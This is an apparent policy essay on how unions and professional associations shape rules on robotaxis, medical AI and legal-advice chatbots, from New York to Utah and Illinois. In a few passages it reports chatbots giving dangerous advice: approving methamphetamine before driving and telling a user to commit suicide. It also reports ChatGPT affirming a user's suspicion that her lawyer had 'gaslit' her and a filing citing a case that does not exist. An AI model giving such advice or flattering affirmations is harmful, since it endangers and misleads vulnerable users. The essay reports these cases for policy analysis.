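Whether delaying robotaxis causes or prevents injuries depends on what they replace. Sam Schwartz's group imagined 2,000 of them in New York City driving 294,000 miles a day, or about 107 million miles a year. If each of those miles replaced one by a human driver, a year's delay would cause about 330 extra injury crashes at Waymo's published rates, about 20 of them with serious injuries. At the lower IIHS rates, it would cause about 130 extra injury crashes.

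If the cars replaced no human driving at all, because every passenger would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed at home, the delay would instead prevent about 70 injury crashes at Waymo's rate. Let s be the share of robotaxi miles that replace human-driven miles, and r the number of injury crashes per mile. The delay causes injuries on balance if

s > r_robotaxi / r_human

The right-hand side is 18% (0.67 / 3.77) with Waymo's figures, 19% with the IIHS figures, and 38% with the 62% reduction in the corrected Hunter College study. Many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber or a taxi, so a delay probably leads to more injuries, though fewer than Waymo's figures imply.

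The calculation assumes that the cars would do as well in a New York winter as they do in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the crash data behind it come only from city streets mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out. It also assumes that the company running the cars is as good as Waymo. A delay could save more people than it harmed if it kept out a much worse operator, or if a state used it to write a winter test. New York's delay has not produced such a test.

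### Comparing the cases

The table includes fights over Uber and similar services because too few fights over driverless vehicles have finished to compare. It leaves out London, Minneapolis and Washington, D.C., where the fights are undecided.

| Place and newcomer | What the law allowed if nobody acted | Who decided | Organised opponents | Rule they won | Result for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
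| New York, robotaxis | Operator required | Governor and legislature | Drivers' unions | Operator rule stayed | Won |
| Massachusetts, robotaxis | Operator required | Governor and legislature | Drivers' unions, Teamsters | Operator rule stayed | Won |
| Illinois, robotaxis | Operator required | Legislature | Service workers' union | Operator rule stayed | Won so far |
| California, robotaxis | Service with permits | State agencies | Taxi drivers, Teamsters, city officials | None | Lost |
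| California, heavy trucks | Forbidden | State agency and governor | Teamsters | Ban lasted until 2026 | Lost, lawsuit pending |
| Texas, cars and trucks | Service allowed | Legislature | Few | None | Lost |
| United States, Uber and Lyft | Disputed | Cities, then state legislatures | Taxi owners | Local bans, some stricter checks | Lost |
| Germany, Uber | Forbidden without a licence | Courts | Taxi owners | Nationwide ban | Won |
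| Japan, ride-hailing | Forbidden | National government | Taxi firms | Taxi firms manage the drivers | Won |
| South Korea, Tada | Allowed by an exception | National Assembly | Taxi owners and drivers | Exception narrowed | Won |
| Chinese cities, Didi | Unclear until 2016 | City governments | Taxi drivers | Costlier cars, local residency | Partly won |
| Wuhan, robotaxis | Service with city permits | City government | Taxi drivers | None visible | Lost |

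The side that existing law favored won eight of the ten cases in which the legal default was clear. Opponents won five of the six cases where the law kept the newcomer out unless somebody changed it, but only one of the four, in South Korea, where the law let the newcomer in.

Who made the decision matches the outcomes less closely. Opponents won four of the six fights that legislatures decided, and lost three of the six that officials or courts decided. Whether opponents were organised can't explain much, because they were organised almost everywhere. The Teamsters were probably the best organised of all, and they lost in California.

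Two of the twelve cases were exceptions to the legal default. California's ban on heavy driverless trucks did not last because the agency that wrote it could also lift it. South Korean taxi owners overcame a law that favoured Tada because they could persuade the National Assembly to rewrite it shortly before an election. A default seems to protect whoever benefits from it only as long as the people able to change it have no strong reason to. This explains both exceptions after the fact, but that is weak evidence, because a rule with enough conditions would fit any twelve cases.

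The evidence for the simpler rule is weak too. If the six victories had fallen at random among the ten clear cases, five or more would have landed in the six places with a restrictive law about 12% of the time (25 of 210 possible arrangements). New York, Massachusetts and Illinois are hardly separate tests, since the same company faced newly organised drivers in all three in the same year. If they count as one case, the chance of a match at least this good rises to 24%.

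The choice of cases introduced another bias. The table covers famous cases and leaves out places where robotaxi companies never applied because they expected to lose, so opponents may win more often than it suggests. Whoever sorted the cases also knew the results, and might have been quicker to call a law "unclear" when it didn't fit the pattern. Finally, where the law is restrictive, the newcomer usually has no customers yet, so the table can't separate how much the law helps opponents from how much it helps them that nobody will miss the service.

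### Predictions that could fail

If the pattern is real, incumbents should win where the law forbids the machine and they only have to block a change. They should lose where an executive agency can give permission, or where a higher government can overrule the one they have persuaded. For driverless vehicles that implies the following:

- New York, Massachusetts and Illinois will have no paid driverless rides at the end of 2027. A legislature that allowed them over the unions' objections would be evidence against the pattern.
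- No American city in a state that already allows robotaxis, such as Atlanta or Philadelphia, will get them removed in 2027 because of drivers' lost income.
- Transport for London will not refuse its consent because of the effect on minicab drivers. A written refusal on that ground would be a clear failure, since an executive body decides there and silence counts as agreement.
- California will still be issuing permits for heavy driverless trucks at the end of 2028.

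The last prediction is the least secure because it assumes that an agency is harder for a union to influence than a legislature. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, controls the agency and has promised the union what it wants. If he restores the ban, the lesson will be that agencies favour the newcomer only when the governor does.

### How AI software differs

In many places a company needs a permit or a change in the law before it can run driverless cars, but it can usually release a chatbot everywhere on the same day, so incumbents have to win a new law to restrict it. The exception is work that the law already reserves for licence holders, where a profession may only need to have the existing rule enforced.

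Software is also hard to see in use. Any taxi driver can photograph a car with an empty driver's seat, but few people know whether a patient has asked a chatbot about a rash or an accountant has used one to draft a letter. Opponents would therefore find it easier to make demands of the company that sells the software, or the licensed person who uses it, than to stop its use. Harm is hard to see too, because a bad answer leaves no wreck or police report. Neither side is likely to have evidence comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles of driving.

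Many people already rely on chatbots. Uber had the same advantage when councils tried to remove it, but Waymo lacks it in New York. A profession that wants to take a chatbot away would have to persuade politicians whose constituents use it and who may use it themselves.

In medicine, law and finance, the incumbents are often AI's customers. Few taxi drivers will buy a robotaxi, but hospitals, law firms and banks buy AI for their staff, and many doctors and lawyers pay for it themselves. They have less reason to want a ban than a rule that lets them use the software and stops others from selling it directly to the public. Japanese taxi firms reached a similar position when they became Waymo's partners. The owners of a hospital or law firm may welcome software that their employees fear, as with taxi firms and their drivers in South Korea.

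## How have doctors, nurses and therapists shaped rules on medical AI?

Associations of doctors and therapists have shaped several American state laws on AI in health care, mostly by persuading legislators that a licensed person should make the final decision. Few legislators opposed their bills in California and Illinois. Doctors had less success in Utah, where a state office, without needing a vote, let a company test software that renews prescriptions. Many doctors use AI themselves, so their associations have mostly asked for control over the software rather than a ban.

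### Insurers' algorithms in California

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. They use software to help with these checks, and a lawsuit filed in 2023 accused UnitedHealth of relying on an algorithm to stop paying for patients' rehabilitation too early. In 2024 the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, State Senator Josh Becker's bill on insurers' use of such software.

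The bill requires a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the matter, to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care based on medical necessity. The insurer's software must use the individual patient's records, must not discriminate and must be open to inspection. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0, and the Assembly's health committee approved it 16 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed the Teamsters' second bill on driverless trucks.

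California's SB 1120 probably passed easily because its main rule was hardly new. The state already allowed only physicians or other competent professionals to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary, and the bill mostly clarified that software could not make that decision. Three associations of insurers told the committee that their members did not let software decide alone. They objected to wording that, as they read it, would have required the reviewer to have the same specialty as the doctor requesting the treatment.

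Doctors and hospitals earn money when insurers approve treatment, so those who supported the bill had a financial interest in it as well as a concern for patients. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group with no such stake, also backed it. The requirement covers only denials, so software can still approve treatment by itself. Wrongful denials are more dangerous for patients than wrongful approvals, and they also reduce doctors' income.

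A doctor's signature guarantees little unless someone checks how the doctor made the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on batches of denials picked out by an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 requires reviewers to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. A reviewer working at Cigna's speed would therefore break the law, but the state would have to check how long each decision took to find out.

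Nurses supplied one of the arguments for the bill. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that Becker was partly responding to a figure from the California Nurses Association, a union, which said that insurers deny about 26% of claims. That figure includes denials by people, so it doesn't show how much harm the software does.

Other states have followed. In *Human-by-Law*, Rinehart (2026) counts seven that passed laws in the previous year requiring human involvement in insurers' coverage or payment decisions. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that such laws will limit what AI can do for people no matter how capable it becomes. That worry applies less to insurance denials than to most rules requiring human sign-off, because few patients want their claims denied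 faster.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further than California in August 2025 and barred anyone from offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and drafting notes, and can use it to record sessions if the client agrees in writing. They can't let it counsel clients, detect their emotions or draw up a treatment plan that no person reviews. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

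The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the law. It represents more than 20,000 licensed social workers but has only about 5,000 active members, so most of those who benefit from the campaign did not pay for it. Olson would have expected this. The chapter's announcement (NASW-IL, 2025) opens by asking readers to join and thanks the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois and the state's medical society for their support. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, according to Southern Illinois Now.

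The main argument for the law is that chatbots can endanger patients in crisis. NASW-IL cites one that told a journalist it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab, and another that told a user to commit suicide. A therapist who gave such advice could lose their licence and be sued. Therapists must also keep what clients tell them confidential, while a technology company may store the conversation and use it for other purposes.

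Protecting jobs was also an open aim, though Yandle's bootleggers usually keep their economic interest quiet. The Illinois department that licenses therapists announced that the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers (IDFPR, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025).

The law also restricts human competitors. According to NASW-IL, it closes a loophole by barring people without a licence from offering therapy even if they avoid protected titles such as "counselor". Life coaches whose work extends into mental health may therefore face fines under what the public knows as a chatbot law. Religious counsellors, peer supporters and publishers of self-help material are exempt. The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so psychiatrists do not appear to face the same limits on using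 AI as psychologists.

General chatbots may also fall outside the act, because its limits on therapeutic communication concern conversations "in a clinical or professional setting", which hardly describes someone using a chatbot at home. A company that built a product for depression and tested it on patients would be easier to fine than one whose general chatbot gives similar advice to far more people.

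Critics of such laws point to the people who have no therapist. Utah's government estimates that up to 500,000 of the state's roughly 3.5 million residents lack adequate behavioural health care. Kyle Hillman, who runs NASW-IL's lobbying, calls the idea that AI can fill the shortage "a dangerous myth". But *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found some evidence that AI could help. About half of the trial's 210 adults received a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the rest stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms among users with depression fell by 51% on average, much more than among people on the waiting list.

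The trial compared the chatbot with no treatment rather than with a therapist, but many people get no treatment when therapists are in short supply. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when one looked dangerous, so the result supports supervised chatbots and is only weak evidence about unmonitored ones. Illinois could have allowed products that passed a trial of this kind, but its law contains no test that a chatbot could pass. By the standard that separates safety rules from job protection, the law is therefore closer to New York's requirement for a human operator than to a rule based on crash records.

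Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025. That year, Utah instead required mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human and restricted the sale of users' data. Utah's rules address deception and privacy, but would do little for a suicidal person who already knows the adviser is a machine.

### Titles and nurses' jobs

Some professions have asked legislators to reserve their titles for people. Since January 2026 Oregon has barred AI systems from calling themselves nurses, and California has barred them from implying that a licensed clinician is giving the advice. The California Medical Association was a sponsor of that law. The American Medical Association, the largest national body for doctors, takes the same view in its press release *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, which distinguishes AI tools from the practice of medicine.

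Title laws, which bar AI systems from being called nurses, place very little burden on honest companies. A patient who believes a nurse has read their message may trust a bad answer, and that belief would be false however good the software became. The laws don't protect many jobs, because a hospital can still replace a nurse with a system called something else.

Nurses have more to fear from automation than doctors. Most are employees, so the hospital keeps any savings, as a trucking company would. Their unions' main defence is staffing law. Since the 2000s, California has required at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical wards. This works much like a human-operator rule, because hospitals can't go below the ratio however good their software becomes. The California Nurses Association demonstrated against AI outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in 2024,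 and nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026 included limits on AI in their demands. Like the Teamsters, nurses can negotiate such limits into a contract.

### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI. Patients pay $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The software asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, then either recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or passes the case to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs, including some psychiatric medicines and birth control. Utah has forbidden it to handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

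Utah law reserved this work for licensed people. But in 2024 the legislature had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office, part of the Department of Commerce, can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Its director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that practitioners see the lines between medical roles as "kind of sacred", while his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

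The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system went live. On 20 April 2026, 11 physicians and physician assistants on the 14-member board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on the wrong dose for months or years. It also complained that financial motives had overridden patient safety.

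The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several doctors had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It also said that the board's role was advisory and that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. North Carolina's dentists could send letters ordering teeth-whiteners out of business, but Utah's doctors, who had a similar grievance, had no comparable power.

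The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews renewals shortly after the software issues them. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Dinsmore reports that doctors must review 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software can act alone, and would then check about 10%.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describe the results Utah published for the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and sent 28 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the 72 agreed with about 66 and wanted more information on the rest. A second doctor reviewed the rest, leaving about two that neither doctor would have renewed on the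 information the software had gathered. Doctors thought about nine of the 28 requests sent to them did not need their attention.

Two renewals in 72 is about 3%, or about 30,000 for every million the software recommends. Many of those would do no harm, since the doctor may only have wanted a recent blood test. But it's hard to say whether 3% is good, because the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and the published results don't show how often they would have agreed with one another's renewals. The state has begun an independent review. In an earlier update, in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious incidents after about three months, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit to trick the system. The office did not yet have solid evidence that patients benefited.

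The business depends on no longer having a doctor approve every request. If a doctor costs the company $180 an hour and spends two minutes on each request, the review costs $6, more than the $4 the patient pays. Reviewing one request in ten would cut the average cost to 60 cents per renewal. Like a rule requiring a human operator in every robotaxi, a permanent sign-off rule would leave the technology legal but remove most of the reason to buy it.

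### What the Utah doctors gained

The board did not stop the pilot, but it got a say in later ones. Boyd's office set up a joint working group with the board, and Nolla Health worked with both before launching its own pilot that autumn. Nolla's software issues first prescriptions for acne creams, which Doctronic's can't do. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, doctors check a sample every week. The software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot covers neither pills nor severe acne.

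The pilot's size limits cost the company little and can prevent harm, because a fault would reach hundreds of patients instead of a whole state. We can't tell whether the board asked for them. But the doctors' protest plausibly improved the oversight without stopping the state from giving software more to do.

National associations wanted more oversight. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to express concern about Doctronic's pilot and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. This was a milder request than the board's own call for suspension. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, called for meaningful oversight of such systems in a *Salt Lake Tribune* opinion article about the pilot.

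Large medical employers were less worried. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of Utah's main hospital systems, joined the state's programme. They employ many of the doctors whose associations object, and they would save money if software did the routine work. South Korea's taxi companies and their drivers disagreed about robotaxis for the same reason.

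Nobody has settled who pays if the software harms a patient. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, wrote in *JAMA Health Forum* that Doctronic's contract with the state was unclear about this. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved system without the scrutiny that the original received. Liability is simpler under a sign-off rule, because the doctor who signs is responsible. That helps patients, but a doctor responsible for thousands of decisions by somebody else's software may be taking on more risk than the fee is worth.

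Liability also affects what a licence means. In the opinion article *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) points out that licensing law has no way to describe a decision made in substance by a machine but signed by a person. Lovén suggests narrower licences for particular uses of AI, modelled on the separate ratings pilots need for different aircraft. Another option is to make the person who signs strictly liable for the result. Either would give patients someone to hold responsible without pretending the doctor had done all the work.

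### What federal law allows

Utah could waive its own laws but not federal ones. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, federal law doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA's decision not to act, which a later administration could reverse. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same problem about Nolla, asking whether its software is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission first.

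A bill in Congress would remove the doubt by letting AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, provided that the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared the system. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill, the Healthy Technology Act, in January 2025. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from September 2025, is broader and would let AI developers apply for waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. Utah's office does roughly the same for state rules.

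The FDA has already let software make some medical decisions. In 2018 it authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The system's maker had to show in a trial that it worked. But nearly all of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA has authorised assist a clinician, and most are for reading medical images.

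Doctors did not try to keep the eye test out, and the AMA, which maintains the codes American doctors use to bill insurers, created one for it. A family doctor with the right camera can offer the test and collect a fee, while a patient due a prescription renewal may pay Doctronic and never contact the practice. Safety can't easily explain why doctors received the two differently, because a patient whose eye disease is missed can go blind. The eye system did have better evidence before its launch than Doctronic had, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently.

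### The American Medical Association

The AMA's policies on AI depend mainly on who controls it. In June 2026 its House of Delegates adopted a policy that AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", according to the AMA. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the delegates also opposed insurers using AI in place of a physician's review and wanted regulations to require doctors to lead any use of AI in health care.

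Doctors themselves were adopting AI quickly. In an AMA survey, 66% of physicians said they had used it in their work in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, often for notes and other paperwork. In a separate AMA survey, 61% feared that insurers' AI was increasing denials. An insurer saves money when its software wrongly refuses a treatment, so doctors have good reason to distrust it. But doctors who charge for each service can also gain when software recommends too much treatment, which SB 1120 does not address.

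Because doctors can use AI themselves, their position is more flexible than the drivers', and it may have begun to change. In August the AMA published a framework in which it insists that doctors remain central to patient care, according to *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). In October it published another, on AI agents that can act with some independence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, says the AMA's position is that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence.

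The AMA's principle that AI can earn authority implies that some amount of evidence would be enough, which drivers' unions have never conceded about driverless vehicles. But the AMA has also ruled out licensing AI as a physician, so it isn't clear how much authority a system could earn. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework made for AI, with common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise. Such a framework would turn the AMA's principle into a test that a company could pass or fail.

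### Does a clinician's approval improve results?

Trials with doctors have had mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Those who could use the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference material. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it seem to have trusted their own first ideas over its answers.

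The same group then tested treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025), which randomly assigned 92 doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Those who used it scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor neither harmed nor improved the result. The study used written cases without real patients, and its marking scheme may reward a chatbot's thoroughness. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may do better alone without making a doctor's check any more useful.

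The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden randomised more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI estimated each woman's risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the rest. The AI-supported group had 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Final results in 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The trial shows that, with AI support, one radiologist can safely replace two for most scans. It did not test AI reading alone, so it does not show that screening can be done without radiologists.

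Doctors may also get worse at checking AI as they come to rely on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. When doctors there worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised and the patients may have differed, but the result resembles the fading attention of people who supervise partly automated cars. Rules that rely on doctors to catch the software's mistakes therefore also depend on doctors keeping up the skill.

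The best argument for keeping clinicians involved comes from patients using chatbots alone. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full description. People who used the same chatbots themselves did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way. They left out details or misunderstood the replies. A clinician knows what to ask, though software that asks a fixed list of questions, as Doctronic's does, might solve part of this problem.

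None of these trials tested a doctor who approves or rejects a machine's finished decision, which is what most sign-off rules require. Utah's first phase comes closest, but it has no comparison group. The state could randomise renewals among software alone, a doctor alone and software with a doctor's approval, and then count dangerous drug combinations, hospital admissions and patients who ran out of medicine, since delay harms people too. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicine, and about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. He has a commercial interest in that claim, and quicker renewals won't solve some of those difficulties, such as the price of the drug.

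A doctor's sign-off is also a poor way to find a fault that affects every patient. California's committee described a model that hospital researchers built to predict which pneumonia patients were in most danger. The model recommended sending people with asthma home, because hospitals had treated them so intensively in the past that few had died. The researchers caught the mistake in testing, before doctors had to catch it patient by patient. A rule requiring such tests would protect patients even when a tired doctor approves whatever appears on the screen.

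### How the predictions from driving held up

Utah fits the pattern from driving, where incumbents mostly lost if an agency could allow driverless vehicles and won if that took a new law. Its doctors lost to an office that could waive the licensing laws without a vote, as the Teamsters lost to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The Healthy Technology Act also fits, since federal law still did not allow AI to prescribe 18 months after Schweikert introduced the bill. The doctors' victory over insurers in California is a weaker match because the new law they needed mostly confirmed an old one.

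Illinois doesn't fit this pattern. Therapists there needed legislators to restrict chatbots that people were already using for something like therapy, and taxi owners in most American cities had failed to get similar limits on Uber. People who talk to a chatbot about their depression are less likely than Uber's riders to campaign for it in public, and those who use a general chatbot may have noticed no change when the law passed. The therapists' opponents were therefore scattered and quiet, while the harm to vulnerable people was easy to describe.

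The law's breadth on paper may also have made it easier to pass, because legislators could vote for it without taking anything away from most of their constituents. If Illinois began fining the makers of popular general chatbots, that would better test whether therapists can win limits on a product with many users.

Utah's legislature will face a similar test when the waivers end, after one to three years. The office must then report what it has learned so that legislators can decide whether to change the law permanently. Medical associations have had most of their success in legislatures. But Pavelle says repeat use of Doctronic's service is "off the charts", and by the time of a vote the company may have the local customers that Uber had in New York and Waymo lacked.

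## How do lawyers' licensing rules treat AI that gives legal advice?

Most American states prohibit people without a law licence from advising others on their own legal problems. Chatbots give this kind of advice every day, and courts have barely begun to consider whether the ban applies to the companies that make them. Lawyers have more control over their profession's rules than any drivers' union or taxi association ever had over theirs, but they have seldom used it against the makers of general chatbots. When they tried to stop earlier legal software, they mostly had to back down.

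### Who decides what only a lawyer may do

Unauthorised practice of law means doing work that the law reserves for lawyers, such as representing somebody else in court. People may always represent themselves. Outside the courtroom, it is harder to tell which work is reserved. New York's highest court has defined the practice of law to include advice "directed to particular clients", according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In New York, a non-lawyer may explain how bankruptcy works but may not tell a neighbour whether to file. The state's attorney general can sue offenders, and judges can hold them in contempt.

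Other states leave enforcement largely to lawyers. In Texas, a committee appointed by the state supreme court enforces the rules. In the late 1990s it had six lawyers and three members of the public, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In North Carolina, the State Bar enforces them. It is a state agency whose governing council is mostly lawyers. The judges who decide what counts as legal advice were nearly all lawyers before they became judges, while few of the officials who decided whether Uber was a taxi company had been taxi drivers.

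The U.S. Supreme Court's 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board also exposed state bars to antitrust suits. But antitrust law does not apply to rules that a state's supreme court adopts itself, because the court is then acting as the state. Lawyers therefore have a protection that a licensing board run by dentists lacks.

Lawyers did not always have this control. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois already banned unlicensed practice, and in 1841 its supreme court used the ban to reject a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court wanted to protect clients from the mistakes of "pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began doing legal work without lawyers, and Illinois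 banned that in 1917.

The bar fought competition from non-lawyers hardest when business was bad, according to Markovich (2026) in *When technology & regulation clash*. Soon after the Great Depression began, the American Bar Association formed a committee on unauthorised practice, and a wave of lawsuits nearly ended the legal help that auto clubs gave their members. Markovich runs the Justice Technology Association, a trade group for companies that sell legal help to consumers, and so has a reason to emphasise lawyers' fear of competition. But the account fits Carollo and colleagues' finding that new competition makes regulation more likely.

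Census records suggest that the bans have worked well. Taylor Poppe, in *Law Jobs*, counted the medical and legal occupations in the census. Medicine went from four in 1880 to 25 in 1990, as nurses, therapists and technicians took over work that doctors had done or never had time for. Law went from one to two, lawyers and judges. Medicine is a larger field, so its smaller occupations are more likely to get their own category, but the difference is still large. A patient who can't get a doctor may see a nurse or a pharmacist, but somebody who can't afford a lawyer often has nobody else to ask. Chatbots now fill much of that gap.

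### Quicken Family Lawyer and LegalZoom

Quicken Family Lawyer was a home computer program that supplied wills, contracts and other forms, with instructions for completing them. The Texas committee sued its publisher, Parsons Technology. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that selling the program was practising law, because even advising somebody whether to file a form takes legal skill (Casebriefs). The judge then banned the sale of two versions in Texas.

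Within months the state legislature changed the definition of practising law to exclude selling software that clearly stated it was not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. On 29 June 1999 the Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*.

The Texas lawyers had a favourable law, a committee to enforce it and a victory in court, but in less than six months legislators allowed Quicken Family Lawyer. New York's drivers had only a favourable law, yet they kept robotaxis out. One difference is that people were already buying the program, while nobody in New York was riding in robotaxis. Legislators also risked little by allowing the program, since a warning label seemed to answer the worry about safety.

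The Texas exemption is still in force and covers "computer software, or similar products". A chatbot company could argue that the exemption already protects ChatGPT, as long as the warning is clear enough.

LegalZoom, which started in 2001, moved the same business online. Customers answer questions on its website, and software turns the answers into a legal document. State bars investigated the company for years, and some customers brought class actions claiming unauthorised practice. Markovich complains that these suits alleged no specific harm. North Carolina's State Bar also objected to a plan that gave LegalZoom's customers access to lawyers.

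In 2015, the year of the ruling against the dentists, LegalZoom filed an antitrust suit against the North Carolina State Bar. They settled that October, agreeing that using software to write a document from a customer's answers is not practising law (*LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. N.C. State Bar*, North Carolina Business Court, 2015). In return, LegalZoom accepted conditions, such as letting customers see the blank template or the finished document.

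The State Bar also agreed to support a similar law and asked the state's voluntary lawyers' association to back the bill, which the association did (North Carolina Bar Association, *President's Message Regarding HB 436*). Staff at the two federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Department of Justice, urged legislators to go further and reserve for lawyers only work that demonstrably requires legal training. The 2016 law lets companies sell automated documents if they register every year and meet seven consumer protection requirements (Rogers 2016, *N.C. Law Regulates LegalZoom, Other Legal Doc Providers*).

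North Carolina's lawyers could no longer keep LegalZoom out, but they got a say in the conditions for operating there. The result was better for the public than what either side first wanted, since any company can meet the conditions and customers get some protection. The lawyers seem to have agreed mainly because they risked losing the antitrust suit. Drivers' unions, which ask legislatures for new rules, have never faced that risk.

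### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 its chief executive, Joshua Browder, planned to have a defendant contest a traffic ticket with help from the company's AI, but backed out after threats of jail. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, later charged the company with deceptive advertising. According to the FTC (2025), the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its documents and advice.

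DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges (ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*). It had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

Under the commission's approach, a company with good evidence could therefore legally compare its chatbot to a lawyer. A state's ban on unauthorised practice makes no exception for software that works well, even if it outperforms every lawyer in the state. But the commission's approach only covers companies that make the comparison. The order against DoNotPay has little effect on a company that never does, however many people rely on its chatbot's advice.

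### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for $10.3 million (Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026)). The dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, who settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it because she had signed a release.

Nippon alleges that Dela Torre then uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT answered that she had, so she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case. When the court denied it, she used ChatGPT again to start a new lawsuit. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon's complaint lists 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the original case alone. At least one of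 her filings cited a case that did not exist.

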